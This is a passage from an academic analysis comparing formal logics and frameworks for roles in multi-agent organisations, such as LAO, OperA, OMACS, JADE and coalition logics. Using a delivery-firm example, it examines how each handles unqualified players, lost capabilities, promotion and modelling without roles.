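If Carla is the only candidate and scores 0 for receipts, OMACS leaves the post empty. DeLoach and colleagues call an organisation *viable* if it could achieve all its goals through some series of permitted assignments, so the firm is not viable if no other role can achieve delivery. Group role assignment has no entry condition, so it gives her the post whatever her score.

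The account based on goals and rules also allows Carla to play the role if it is consistent with her own attitudes, even though she will never issue a receipt.

A shortfall can also stay hidden until somebody needs the missing capability. *Adding Organizations and Roles as Primitives to the JADE Framework* (Baldoni, Boella and colleagues) extends JADE, a framework for programming agents in Java. Its organisations and roles exchange messages with the players, which may run on other platforms. When an agent applies for a role, the organisation sends it the requirements, and the agent replies whether it can meet them. An agent may lie in its reply, and the role detects this only when it asks the player to carry out the requirement. Carla could therefore remain a driver until a customer first asked for a receipt.

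Baldoni and colleagues consider this an advantage, because nobody has to verify requirements that a player never uses. That is reasonable for receipts, but not for a requirement such as being able to stop the van in an emergency, because that ability is rarely needed and the first failure may cause a serious accident.

### A driver who loses a capability

Suppose that drivers again need to control only delivery (d). Ana is the only driver, Ben is the mechanic, and a parcel is waiting when Ana injures her arm and can no longer drive.

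In LAO, d belongs to c(Ana,w) before the injury but not to c(Ana,w′) in the next state. The entry condition applies in every state, so Ana is not a driver in w′. She cannot keep the role during sick leave or a notice period, and she loses it even if nobody notices the injury or dismisses her.

The post is now vacant, and a vacant role cannot be in charge of anything. Unless another role is in charge of delivery in w′, nobody is responsible for the parcel. The rules do not transfer the task, so the modeller has to transfer it, which changes the structure of the organisation. *A Formal Semantics for Agent (Re)Organization* covers such changes with its reorganisation actions.

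The supervising duty in LAO ought to help, since it makes the supervisor responsible again when the agent who received a task fails. But it applies only if

H*ᵥᵤ*φ ∧ X¬φ,

meaning that the agents V, in their roles U, attempt φ and φ does not follow. An attempt requires the capability. If Ana injures her arm before she attempts the delivery, no attempt fails and the duty never applies. Dignum and Dignum illustrate the duty with a programmer who falls ill, but their formula misses this case if the illness comes before the attempt.

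One repair is to make the duty also apply when the task is unfinished and no player of the role has the capability for it. A simpler solution is for the supervisor to keep delivery as an objective after delegating it to the driver. The delegation rule allows this but does not require it.

LAO gives a stranger result if Ana is the supervisor when she injures her arm. A supervisor must have control over delivery, and gains control over route approval from the post. Once Ana cannot drive, she loses the post and the power to approve routes, even though approving a route requires no driving. By contrast, if a supervisor's signature counts as approval, Ana's signature remains effective for as long as she holds the post.

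Under OperA's obligations, Ana remains a driver and is in violation until she recovers or leaves. Delivery is still an objective of her role, so she is responsible for a parcel that she cannot deliver. The gatekeeper's norm concerns only admission, so it does not oblige anyone to remove her or find a substitute. The firm needs another norm for that, such as one requiring the supervisor to reassign a driver's parcels within a day.

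In OMACS, a decline in an agent's score for its current role does not always lead to a reorganisation, but the team must reorganise if the score falls to 0. The agent's goal remains on the organisation's list, and the organisation can assign another agent to it, postpone it or pursue a different goal. The organisation removes the goal only if nobody can ever achieve it.

Suppose the firm has a rule that Ben takes over Ana's assignment if she becomes incapable and he is capable. Ben is already repairing a van, and a policy limits each agent to one role. The rule would give him two roles, so the system rejects the result and searches for the best assignment. If Ben's potential is 0.9 for the repair and 0.8 for the delivery, he continues with the repair, leaving the parcel undelivered and no particular agent responsible for it.

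In the JADE version, if Ana is injured, she remains a driver until the role asks her to do something that she cannot do. Her failure then ends the enactment, as a refusal would.

Ending the enactment also destroys the role instance, the object that represents Ana's particular post as driver. If that object contains the only record of the parcel, the task disappears with it, so the programmer should store tasks in the organisation. Baldoni and colleagues base their software on a theory by Boella and van der Torre, but in that theory a role can pass from one agent to another along with its current goals, so Ana's successor would inherit the task.

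### A power held through another post

The firm now creates a post of manager, which requires control over route approval (p). Only the post of supervisor gives this power. Ana has recovered and is the supervisor:

c(Ana) = {d}, cr(Ana, supervisor) = {d, p}, cn(manager) = {p}

In LAO, Ana cannot become manager even though she approves routes every day through another role. An agent can enter a role only if cn, the set of capabilities the role requires, is a subset of c, the set of capabilities the agent has without any role. The manager role requires {p}, and Ana has only {d} without a role. If no agent controls p without a role, nobody can ever be manager.

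Axiom A27, as printed, and Definition 17 conflict on powers of delegation. If the manager must be able to put drivers in charge of parcels, Ana's power to do so as supervisor counts towards the new post under A27 but not under Definition 17.

Adding p to c(Ana) when she becomes supervisor would also admit her, but she could then approve routes in every role. Adding to c(Ana) would suit a skill she learned in the post, since she would keep it after leaving. Many real promotions, like that of the logistics company's load manager, depend on such experience.

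In OMACS, Ana would qualify as manager if the designer had raised her score for approving routes when she became supervisor. In OperA, the gatekeeper would ask whether she can approve routes, and she could truthfully say yes. If this counts as a capability, she becomes manager, but she is in violation as soon as she stops being supervisor.

In Boella and van der Torre's model, the post of supervisor can itself play the role of manager. This suits a manager who remains supervisor, but not an ordinary promotion, because whoever took over Ana's old post as supervisor would become manager too. The institution's rules can also restrict the order in which agents acquire roles, for example by requiring a teaching assistant to be a student first.

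Baldoni and colleagues planned a protocol that would let one role call a power of another if the first role's player showed the right credentials. The firm could then drop the requirement. As manager, Ana could get routes approved through the supervisor's role without holding the power to approve them herself.

LAO can admit promotion with a fairly small change. The obvious idea is to count everything that the agent controls through its other roles:

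cn(r,w) ⊆ c(a,w) ∪ the union of cr(a,q,w) for every other role q that a plays in w.

This condition admits Ana, but it also lets an agent qualify for each of two roles by holding the other. Suppose the supervisor had to control the budget, which only the manager's post allows. Ana could then hold both posts together, because each would provide what the other required, even though she would qualify for neither post alone.

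To prevent this, the model should require that one can list the agent's roles in w as r₁, …, rₙ such that, for every i,

cn(rᵢ,w) ⊆ c(a,w) ∪ cr(a,r₁,w) ∪ … ∪ cr(a,rᵢ₋₁,w).

The agent must qualify for its first role with its own capabilities, and for each later role with those plus the capabilities gained from earlier roles. Ana can qualify as supervisor first and then as manager. If each role required a capability that only the other gave, no order of the two would meet this condition. For an agent with one role the condition is unchanged, and every model that satisfies the old condition also satisfies the new one.

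The change needs one addition. In the original logic, everything that a role requires is among the agent's own capabilities, and the carry-over rule makes those available in the role. Ana's control over p now comes from being supervisor, so she might be unable to approve a route *as manager*. The model should therefore also require

cn(r,w) ⊆ cr(a,r,w).

Axiom A10, under which a player has the required capabilities itself, must then change from Cᵣφ → Cₐφ to Cᵣφ → Cₐᵣφ.

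Even so, Ana must remain supervisor for as long as she is manager. To let her give up the supervisor post, the firm would have to check the requirement only when she becomes manager, against what she controlled in the previous state. If the firm checked every capability this way, an injured driver would keep the job. It could instead check powers only on entry to a role and skills in every state, but then LAO would have to distinguish powers from skills.

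### Whether a role can take a capability away

Suppose the firm creates a post of safety inspector and does not want inspectors to repair vans, so that nobody inspects their own work. Ben controls d and v, where v is the repair of the van. By the carry-over rule, c ⊆ cr, he also controls both as inspector.

One could replace that rule with

cr(a,r,w) = (c(a,w) \ loss(r)) ∪ gain(r),

where loss(r) and gain(r) are the facts that role r removes and adds. With v in loss(inspector), Ben does not control the repair as inspector. Of the formulas that connect an agent to its roles, only A11, under which an agent keeps its own capabilities in a role, depends on the old rule. The technical cost is therefore low.

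But Ben could still repair the van as mechanic and then inspect it, unless the firm makes the two posts incompatible, which LAO can express:

¬(play(a, inspector) ∧ play(a, mechanic))

DeLoach and colleagues give a similar policy for a conference, under which the person who makes the final decisions cannot be an author of any paper.

The new formula also describes skills poorly. Ben still knows how to repair vans after the firm appoints him inspector. If he repairs one while on duty as inspector, the van works, even if loss(inspector) includes van repair. The carry-over rule is therefore right for skills, and the firm needs a prohibition to stop him from doing repairs as inspector.

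A prohibition gives a weaker guarantee, because Ben may ignore it and pass his own repair. The firm could prevent this by requiring a second signature from someone who did not work on the van. LAO has no prohibitions. Its axiom A24 is meant to keep players to their role's objectives, but even a working version would limit only what Ben attempts, not what he is capable of.

The firm can, however, withhold official powers. If the power to make payments comes with the post of accountant, it does not belong to c(Ana), and the carry-over rule does not give it to her as auditor. The firm can also withdraw keys and tools. When Ben hands in the workshop key, he may lose control over repairs in every role, and LAO can represent this as a change in c from one state to the next.

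The carry-over rule therefore causes little trouble if c contains only what agents bring with them, but it causes problems if a modeller includes official powers in c, because playing a role can then never remove them.

### The verdicts

| Account | Four of five capabilities | Capability lost in the post | Who answers for the task | Power from another post | Removing a capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
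| LAO | barred | enactment ends at once | another role, if one is in charge | does not count | not possible through a role |
| Obligations (OperA) | depends on the gatekeeper's norm | stays, in violation | the driver | unclear | can forbid its use |
| Scores (OMACS) | barred at 0, otherwise ranked | must reorganise at 0 | no particular agent | counts if the designer raises the score | not possible through a role |
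| Goals and rules | admitted if consistent | stays, but plans fail | the driver | not considered | can add a rule against its use |
| Roles as powers | must be able to perform the acts that count | in JADE, ends at the first failed request | the next player, if the role keeps its goals | a role can play a role | can withhold powers but not skills |

Some of these disagreements are about how organisations choose to operate. A firm that transports explosives may require all five capabilities, while a parcel service short of drivers may accept four. Any firm also has to decide whether an injured driver's parcels remain the driver's responsibility, go back to the supervisor or go on a shared list. A logic cannot settle these questions, but a designer who adopts one of the models may accept its answers without noticing.

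Other differences come from what each model is for. Dignum and Dignum want to analyse whether a structure can reach its objectives, which is easier if every player is qualified. They do not claim that firms dismiss injured drivers on the spot. OperA has to describe strangers who may fall short after they join, and OMACS needs numbers to compare because it has to produce an assignment. The account based on goals and rules is for the programmer of an agent. A firm could use LAO to check its design and OperA to run the organisation, provided it recognises that states missing from LAO can still occur.

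The obstacle to promotion in LAO results from using c in the entry condition and belongs to neither group. Dignum and Dignum give no reason why a power held through one post should not count towards entry to another.

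## Modelling agents without roles: what is saved and what is lost

Carla's missing receipt and Ana's failed promotion are problems only in models that contain roles. If a model records only what each agent controls, it has no post from which Carla could be excluded, and Ana controls approvals whatever she is doing. Such a model also leaves less room for mistakes. Of the eight formulas that connect an agent to its roles in the Logic of Agent Organizations (LAO), three fail, and a model without roles needs none of the eight.

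### Facts with a single owner

Coalition logics describe what groups of agents can achieve together. Their typical formula means that a coalition C can cooperate to make φ true, whatever the agents outside C do. Most of these logics do not explain where such powers come from. In *On the Dynamics of Delegation, Cooperation, and Control*, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2005) use a logic of propositional control, in which all powers come from control over facts. Every fact belongs to exactly one agent, and only that agent can make it true or false. This suits many computer systems, where each variable is set by a single component.

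In simplified notation, the logic has three notions of what a coalition can do:

- can(C, φ): the members of C can set their own facts so that φ is true, while all other facts stay as they are.
- controls(C, φ): C can make φ true and can also make it false.
- ensure(C, φ): C can set its own facts so that φ is true whatever the other agents do with theirs.

The last is definable from the first, because C can ensure φ exactly if it can reach a situation in which the others cannot make φ false:

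ensure(C, φ) = can(C, ¬can(others, ¬φ)).

Suppose in the delivery firm Ana owns d (the parcel is delivered) and p (the route is approved), Ben owns v (the van is repaired), and all three are false. Ana can bring about "delivered and approved" but not "delivered and repaired". Once Ben has repaired the van, she can make "delivered and repaired" true or false, so she controls it for the moment. She still cannot ensure it, because Ben could break the van again. In LAO she never has the capability for this result, because it does not follow from the facts she controls.

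Dignum and Dignum objected to single ownership because several agents can often control the same fact. In the original delivery firm, for example, both Ana and Ben can deliver the parcel. A modeller can avoid this problem by splitting the fact in two, "Ana has delivered the parcel" and "Ben has delivered the parcel", and defining "delivered" as "one of them has delivered it". Each can then bring about delivery, and neither can undo what the other has done. So the restriction is less severe than it looks, although the modeller has to work out in advance how the agents' contributions combine.

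In return, the properties of the logic are well understood. In *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control*, van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge (2010) prove that the rules of an extended version are sound and complete, so that one can derive exactly the formulas that hold in all models. A situation consists only of the truth value and the owner of each fact. With n agents and k facts there are

2ᵏ × nᵏ

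situations, which makes 64 for two agents and three facts. Checking whether a formula is true in a given model, or whether any model makes it true, is PSPACE-complete. This means that a program needs only a moderate amount of memory, but may need a very long time on large models. For LAO, Dignum and Dignum prove neither completeness nor a limit of this kind.

### Handing control to another agent

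In the original logic of propositional control, the same agent always controls a given fact. Van der Hoek and his co-authors found this unrealistic, since human organisations transfer power all the time. They add that the designer of an open system may not know in advance which agents will fill which roles. They respond by making control transferable, without using roles.

The basic step is give(i, f, j), in which agent i gives fact f to agent j. Agent i must own f beforehand and no longer owns it afterwards, and the truth of f does not change. Designers can combine such steps into programs with sequences, choices, repetitions and tests. Suppose that Ana also owns b, "the budget is released", and that Ben owns his half of the split fact, "Ben has delivered the parcel", or d*ᵇ*. The following program makes Ben her successor:

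controls(Ben, d*ᵇ*)? ; give(Ana, p, Ben) ; give(Ana, b, Ben)

The question mark stands for a test that Ben must pass for the program to continue. The test serves as an entry condition, and the two transfers replace the capabilities a role would give him. Because the program tests Ben only once, he keeps his new powers if he later loses the ability to deliver. A supervisor who injures an arm therefore does not lose the power to approve routes, as happens in LAO.

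Transfers can also imitate a rotating position. In an example by van der Hoek and colleagues, each agent can raise a flag to request a shared resource. A program goes round the agents in order, and whoever has the resource passes it to the next agent with a raised flag. An agent that raised its flag controls the resource once the program has gone through all the others. If the resource is the power to approve routes, the firm has a rotating supervisor without a supervisor role.

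A transfer moves only one fact at a time, so a handover program must list every fact that comes with the job. If the firm gives its supervisors a new power, it has to change every handover program. Each fact also has a single owner, so two supervisors cannot both own p. An agent that owns a fact can always choose its next owner. Van der Hoek and colleagues call this second-order control, as opposed to first-order control over whether the fact is true. Few firms would let supervisors pass on the post to anyone they chose, but the logic cannot separate the power to approve routes from the power to appoint the next approver.

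The set of agents is also fixed, although van der Hoek and colleagues give open systems as a reason for their work. A modeller can include likely newcomers from the start as agents that own nothing, but has to know who they are.

These logics also do not represent who will do the work. For results that concern only facts, a coalition can achieve something if and only if its members could give everything they own to one of them, who could then achieve it alone. The test depends on the coalition's pooled powers, not on its coordination. A coalition logic therefore gives the same result for the Dutch gas market before and after the monopolist disappears, whereas LAO distinguishes the two cases by who is in charge.

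### Roles as a design tool

Another argument for leaving roles out applies to closed systems. Once the designers have built every agent to fit its roles, an entry condition excludes no agent, and the running system no longer needs the roles. A compiler can similarly check a program's types and then omit them from the code that runs.

This argument is sound for a team whose members and tasks stay the same, but it weakens when a member has to be replaced. In the search and rescue example, bot2 takes over the search when bot3's sensor degrades. If the system has kept only a list of what bot3 does, it cannot separate the search tasks from bot3's own maintenance, such as recharging its battery. For this reason OMACS keeps roles at runtime, although it assumes that all robots are honest and cooperative. Even a closed system can therefore need roles if it has to reorganise itself.

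### Ranks and responsibilities without roles

An organisation can have a structure without having roles. In their logic of 2007, Dignum and Dignum rank the agents themselves and make individual agents responsible for results. One of their examples has four agents. Agent a ranks above b and c, and c ranks above d. The organisation wants either both p and q, or r. Agent b controls p, d controls q, and a and c together are capable of r. Agent a is responsible for the whole objective and can proceed as follows:

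1. Agent a makes b responsible for p and c responsible for q.
2. Agent c, who cannot bring about q, makes d responsible for it.
3. Agents b and d bring about p and q.

Delegation thus requires ranks, but it does not require roles.

Dignum and Dignum also use this logic to describe organisations from a laboratory experiment on military command. Agents a₁ and a₂ can carry out search and rescue missions, and a₃ and a₄ can clear mines. The commander of one base directs a₁ and a₃, who together can complete one rescue and one clearance but not two rescues. If the mission changes to two rescues, the commander can ask for a₂ as well, and adding a₂ makes the organisation capable of both.

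The base commander in this example is an agent, but "base commander" is the name of a post. Dignum and Dignum acknowledge this simplification, describing the agents in their ranking as role-enacting actors and noting that in reality responsibilities belong to roles or positions. Their logic merges each role with its player. This is harmless until a new commander arrives, when the modeller must add a new agent and rewrite every rank and responsibility that mentioned the old one.

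The later logic separates the two, which requires more machinery:

| Part of the model | 2007 logic | Later logic |
|---|---|---|
| Label on a transition | a set of agents | a set of agent-role pairs |
| Capabilities | one set for each agent | sets for agents, for roles, and for agents in roles |
| Ranks | between agents | between roles |
| Responsible for results | agents | roles, through their players |
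| Operators for one agent's action | five | ten |

With this machinery, a new commander changes only the enactment relation. The modeller can state what a post requires and what it adds, and can distinguish what Ana does as driver from what she does as supervisor. Dignum and Dignum also emphasise that the modeller can compare two organisations with the same structure whose agents have different capabilities. In the 2007 logic, two organisations with different agents have different structures by definition, so the modeller has to match them up by hand.

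Some differences between the two logics are unrelated to roles. For example, the later one adds the organisation's shared knowledge and changes the definition of a group in control. The 2007 logic required every member to influence every possible transition, whereas the later one requires only that at least one member influence each transition.

### Turning each agent-role pair into an agent

Perhaps the later logic could keep its benefits without having roles, by treating each agent-role pair as an agent in its own right. Ana would become two agents, Ana/driver and Ana/supervisor. The translation is simple:

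- For each agent a and role r, add a new agent a/r.
- In a state where a plays r, a/r controls the facts in cr(a,r,w). In all other states it controls nothing.
- Replace the label (a,r) on each transition with a/r.

Every statement about what an agent can do, attempts or achieves in a role keeps its truth value after the translation, because the definitions for agents in roles have the same form as those for agents. For example, if Ana as supervisor sees to it that the route is approved, then in the translated model the agent Ana/supervisor sees to it. Roles can therefore be eliminated as far as action in a role is concerned.

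Using agent-role pairs instead of agents can increase the number of possible labels. Three agents have 2³ = 8 possible labels, since each agent is either on a transition's label or not. With four roles there are up to 12 pairs, and so up to 2¹² = 4,096 possible labels. If each agent has one role and keeps it, there are only three pairs and again eight labels, so roles add no labels. If each agent has one role at a time but may change it, up to 5³ = 125 labels can occur, because each agent is either absent or present in one of four roles. These increases matter less than the numbers suggest, because a program does not have to list every possible label, and storing one label takes 12 yes-or-no entries instead of three.

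But the translation loses the fact that Ana/driver and Ana/supervisor are the same person. Suppose there are two possible transitions. In one, Ana delivers the parcel as driver, and in the other she delivers it as supervisor and also approves the route. In LAO, Ana sees to it that the parcel is delivered, because she influences both transitions and both lead to delivery. Neither Ana/driver nor Ana/supervisor does so, since each influences only one transition.

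Under the later definition of group control, Ana/driver and Ana/supervisor together see to it that the parcel is delivered. Under the 2007 definition they do not, because neither member influences both transitions. But a group of two agents could also consist of two people, such as Ana and Ben, and the difference often matters. If Ana falls ill, the firm loses both its driver and its supervisor. If a payment needs signatures from two people, Ana/driver and Ana/supervisor must not count as two. A rule that nobody may be both inspector and mechanic has no meaning unless the model records which of the new agents belong to the same person.

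The translation also loses the role as something that outlasts its players. When Ben succeeds Ana as driver, Ana/driver stops acting and Ben/driver starts. In LAO, the requirements, objectives and rank stay attached to the driver role, although the logic's definition of initiative handles some successions badly. After the translation, the modeller has to copy all three from Ana/driver to Ben/driver. With three agents, the single statement that supervisors rank above drivers becomes up to nine statements, one for each combination of a possible supervisor and a possible driver.

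A modeller can repair this by recording which new agents share a player, which share a role, and which are currently active. But each group of new agents that share a player then represents an agent in the old sense, each group that share a role represents a role, and the record of the active ones is the enactment relation. The repaired translation therefore contains everything it was meant to remove. A theory of action can do without roles, but a model needs them to describe succession or keep track of people with several posts.

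### An all-purpose role

The all-purpose role that Dignum and Dignum mention but do not pursue would let agents act outside their posts without giving up the pairs. It requires no capabilities, and every agent can play it in every state. With the name "agent" for this role, the natural definition is

cn(agent,w) = ∅ and cr(a,agent,w) = c(a,w).

The role "agent" has an empty set of requirements, so everyone meets its entry condition, and it adds nothing to what its player already controls. Ana's private errand with the van is then labelled (Ana, agent) and doesn't count as an act of the driver or the supervisor.

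If "agent" is the only role anyone has, the label (Ana, agent) contains the same information as the label "Ana", so the part of LAO that deals with individual action works as if there were no roles. The 2007 logic can rank one agent above another, but agents that share a single role cannot have different ranks. To reproduce a chain of command, the modeller would have to give each agent its own nominal role.

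The all-purpose role also weakens entry conditions. With this role, Carla can load the van, deliver the parcel and refuel. The entry condition still keeps her out of the driver's post, but it no longer keeps her from doing most of a driver's work. This may be sensible for a parcel service, but a firm that transports explosives would need a separate prohibition, which LAO cannot express.

The all-purpose role also complicates the definition of a well-defined organisation, because in LAO a role has the initiative for anything its players attempt. Suppose the firm wants its vans washed, no post includes this task, and Carla is certain to wash them sooner or later because she likes clean vans. The all-purpose role then has the initiative for clean vans, so the firm counts by definition as well-defined for this task, although it has assigned the task to nobody. The definition should therefore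 ignore the all-purpose role.

### Roles without required capabilities

AGR (Agent-Group-Role) keeps roles but drops the entry conditions, a less radical option than removing roles. *From Organisational Structure to Organisational Behaviour Formalisation* (Jonker and Treur, 2021) describes an agent in AGR as simply an active entity that communicates and plays roles in groups. An agent may have several roles, and each role belongs to one group.

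They illustrate this with a bank's call centre. A client's request reaches a receptionist in a client service group. The agent that plays receptionist is also the distributor in another group, where it passes the request to the work manager of a local bank. The work manager is also the distributor in a group of bank employees and passes the request to one of them. Without any list of capabilities, the roles determine who communicates with whom, and the request gets from one group to the next because the same agent has a role in both.

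MOISE+ also models organisations as structures of roles, groups and the links between them. According to Jonker and Treur, it differs from AGR by describing tasks explicitly, through goals, plans, resources and actions. In their description, these set out what the player of a role should do and what to use, and there is no capability test for who may play the role.

LAO can imitate such models if every role requires nothing of its players and adds nothing to them. Roles then still have objectives and ranks, still outlast their players, and still show in what capacity an agent acts. But the organisation loses the guarantee that a role's player can do the job, so somebody has to choose the players sensibly.

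Jonker and Treur provide a guarantee in a different way, by placing requirements on an agent's behaviour. They describe each role by how its outputs depend on its inputs over time, for example "the player answers every request within 10 seconds". An agent may fill the role only if its own behaviour logically implies this:

behaviour(a) ⊨ behaviour(r)

A program that always answers within five seconds qualifies, but one that could answer within one second and sometimes ignores a request does not. In this respect the condition is stricter than LAO's entry condition, which establishes only what an agent could do.

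Two further conditions concern how the roles fit together. Messages between agents must be as reliable as the design assumes, and where the design links roles in different groups, one agent must fill both. In their factory example, one division makes components and another assembles them. The agent that plans component production also represents its division in meetings with the other division. It must update the plan when it receives news of progress, pass this news to the other division's representative, and revise the plan when it learns which components the other division needs. If two agents split these roles, each would have to use or pass on information that only the other had received, with no channel between them.

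These strict conditions let the designer reuse proofs. Jonker and Treur show that the groups and the whole organisation behave as specified if the roles, the messages and the links between groups do, and if the designer has correctly derived the behaviour of the groups and the organisation from them. The firm can then replace one qualified agent with another without repeating the analysis. A model without roles has no such intermediate step, so a new agent may require a new proof for the whole system.

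However, a requirement about behaviour is hard to apply to unfamiliar agents. To establish that an applicant always answers within 10 seconds, the organisation needs a reliable description of the applicant's program, which it lacks in an open system. It can check a record of the agent's actions against the requirement, but this can show only that the agent has broken the requirement, not that it never will. The condition also excludes agents that usually comply. An agent that answers one request late never met the condition for playing the role, whereas in OperA it would only have broken one of the role's rules.

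Some capability requirements also return in the details. The formal definition requires an agent to handle every kind of input and output that the role uses, which is an entry condition on communication. In the accompanying explanation, however, Jonker and Treur treat a relevant overlap as enough. Capabilities play a larger part in the 2007 framework they developed with two other researchers, in which the organisation allocates another agent to a role if the current one loses a required capability.

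### Experiments with and without roles

None of these arguments shows how much difference roles make in practice. Measuring that would require having the same agents do the same work with and without roles. Neither van der Hoek and his co-authors, nor Dignum and Dignum, nor Jonker and Treur report such an experiment. The simulations of OMACS and its extension compare ways of filling roles, and every condition includes roles.

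The military experiment that Dignum and Dignum analyse does not isolate the effect of roles either. Its researchers designed two kinds of organisation, one grouped by speciality and one by location, and a kind of mission to suit each. Both organisations had commanders with subordinates, so the experiment compares different structures. In the formal version, the organisations also have different members. The base has only one rescue agent, so it cannot carry out two rescues, with or without ranks and roles.

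A fair comparison of teams with and without roles would be hard to design, because assigning a role usually also gives an agent instructions, contacts and access to tools. If only the team with roles got these, its success might have little to do with roles. Both teams would therefore need the same information and equipment. The test would also have to include a change of personnel, because with a fixed team and one role for each goal, OMACS would choose the same assignment if the designer scored the robots for the goals directly. Roles could be useful when a robot leaves halfway through a search and another, which knows nothing of its predecessor, has to continue it.
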